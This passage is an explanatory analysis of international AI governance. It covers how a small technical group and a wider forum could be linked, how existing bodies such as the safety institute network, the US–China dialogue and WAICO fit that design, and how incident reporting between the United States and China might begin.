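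How the small and wide groups are connected matters more than how many seats each has. Under the mandate for the European force talks, outsiders received briefings but could not change the result. Many states would find that arrangement hard to accept for AI, because rules on models or chips could directly limit what they may buy or build. At a minimum, the small group would need to publish its methods, report its findings without revealing secrets, and explain why it had rejected an outsider's proposal. Letting the wide group amend the general rules would give it more influence, but would slow the process and might drive away the states with the most advanced AI.

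The existing bodies do not fit this design very well. The network of safety institutes has the right skills for the small track but does not include China. The US–China dialogue includes the two most important governments but has not yet published any technical work. Among the wider forums, WAICO could compete with the UN Dialogue, but Guey and colleagues think it will most likely help developing countries agree on a position before they go there. They also cite Cihon, Maas and Kemp, who found that having many separate forums has drawbacks but lets governments experiment.

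The network's members also disagree about what a wide track should do. They can test models together, but they may still disagree about who should act on the results. Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission signed the September appeal for a possible UN-based institution. The other five members (Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States) were not among the first signatories.

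Incident reports would be easier to start with than inspections. The United States and China could exchange urgent details through their own channel, then send a shorter account to all UN members once it was safe to publish. A country whose systems had been breached would need to be told sooner. The two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, and their companies would have to report incidents to them.
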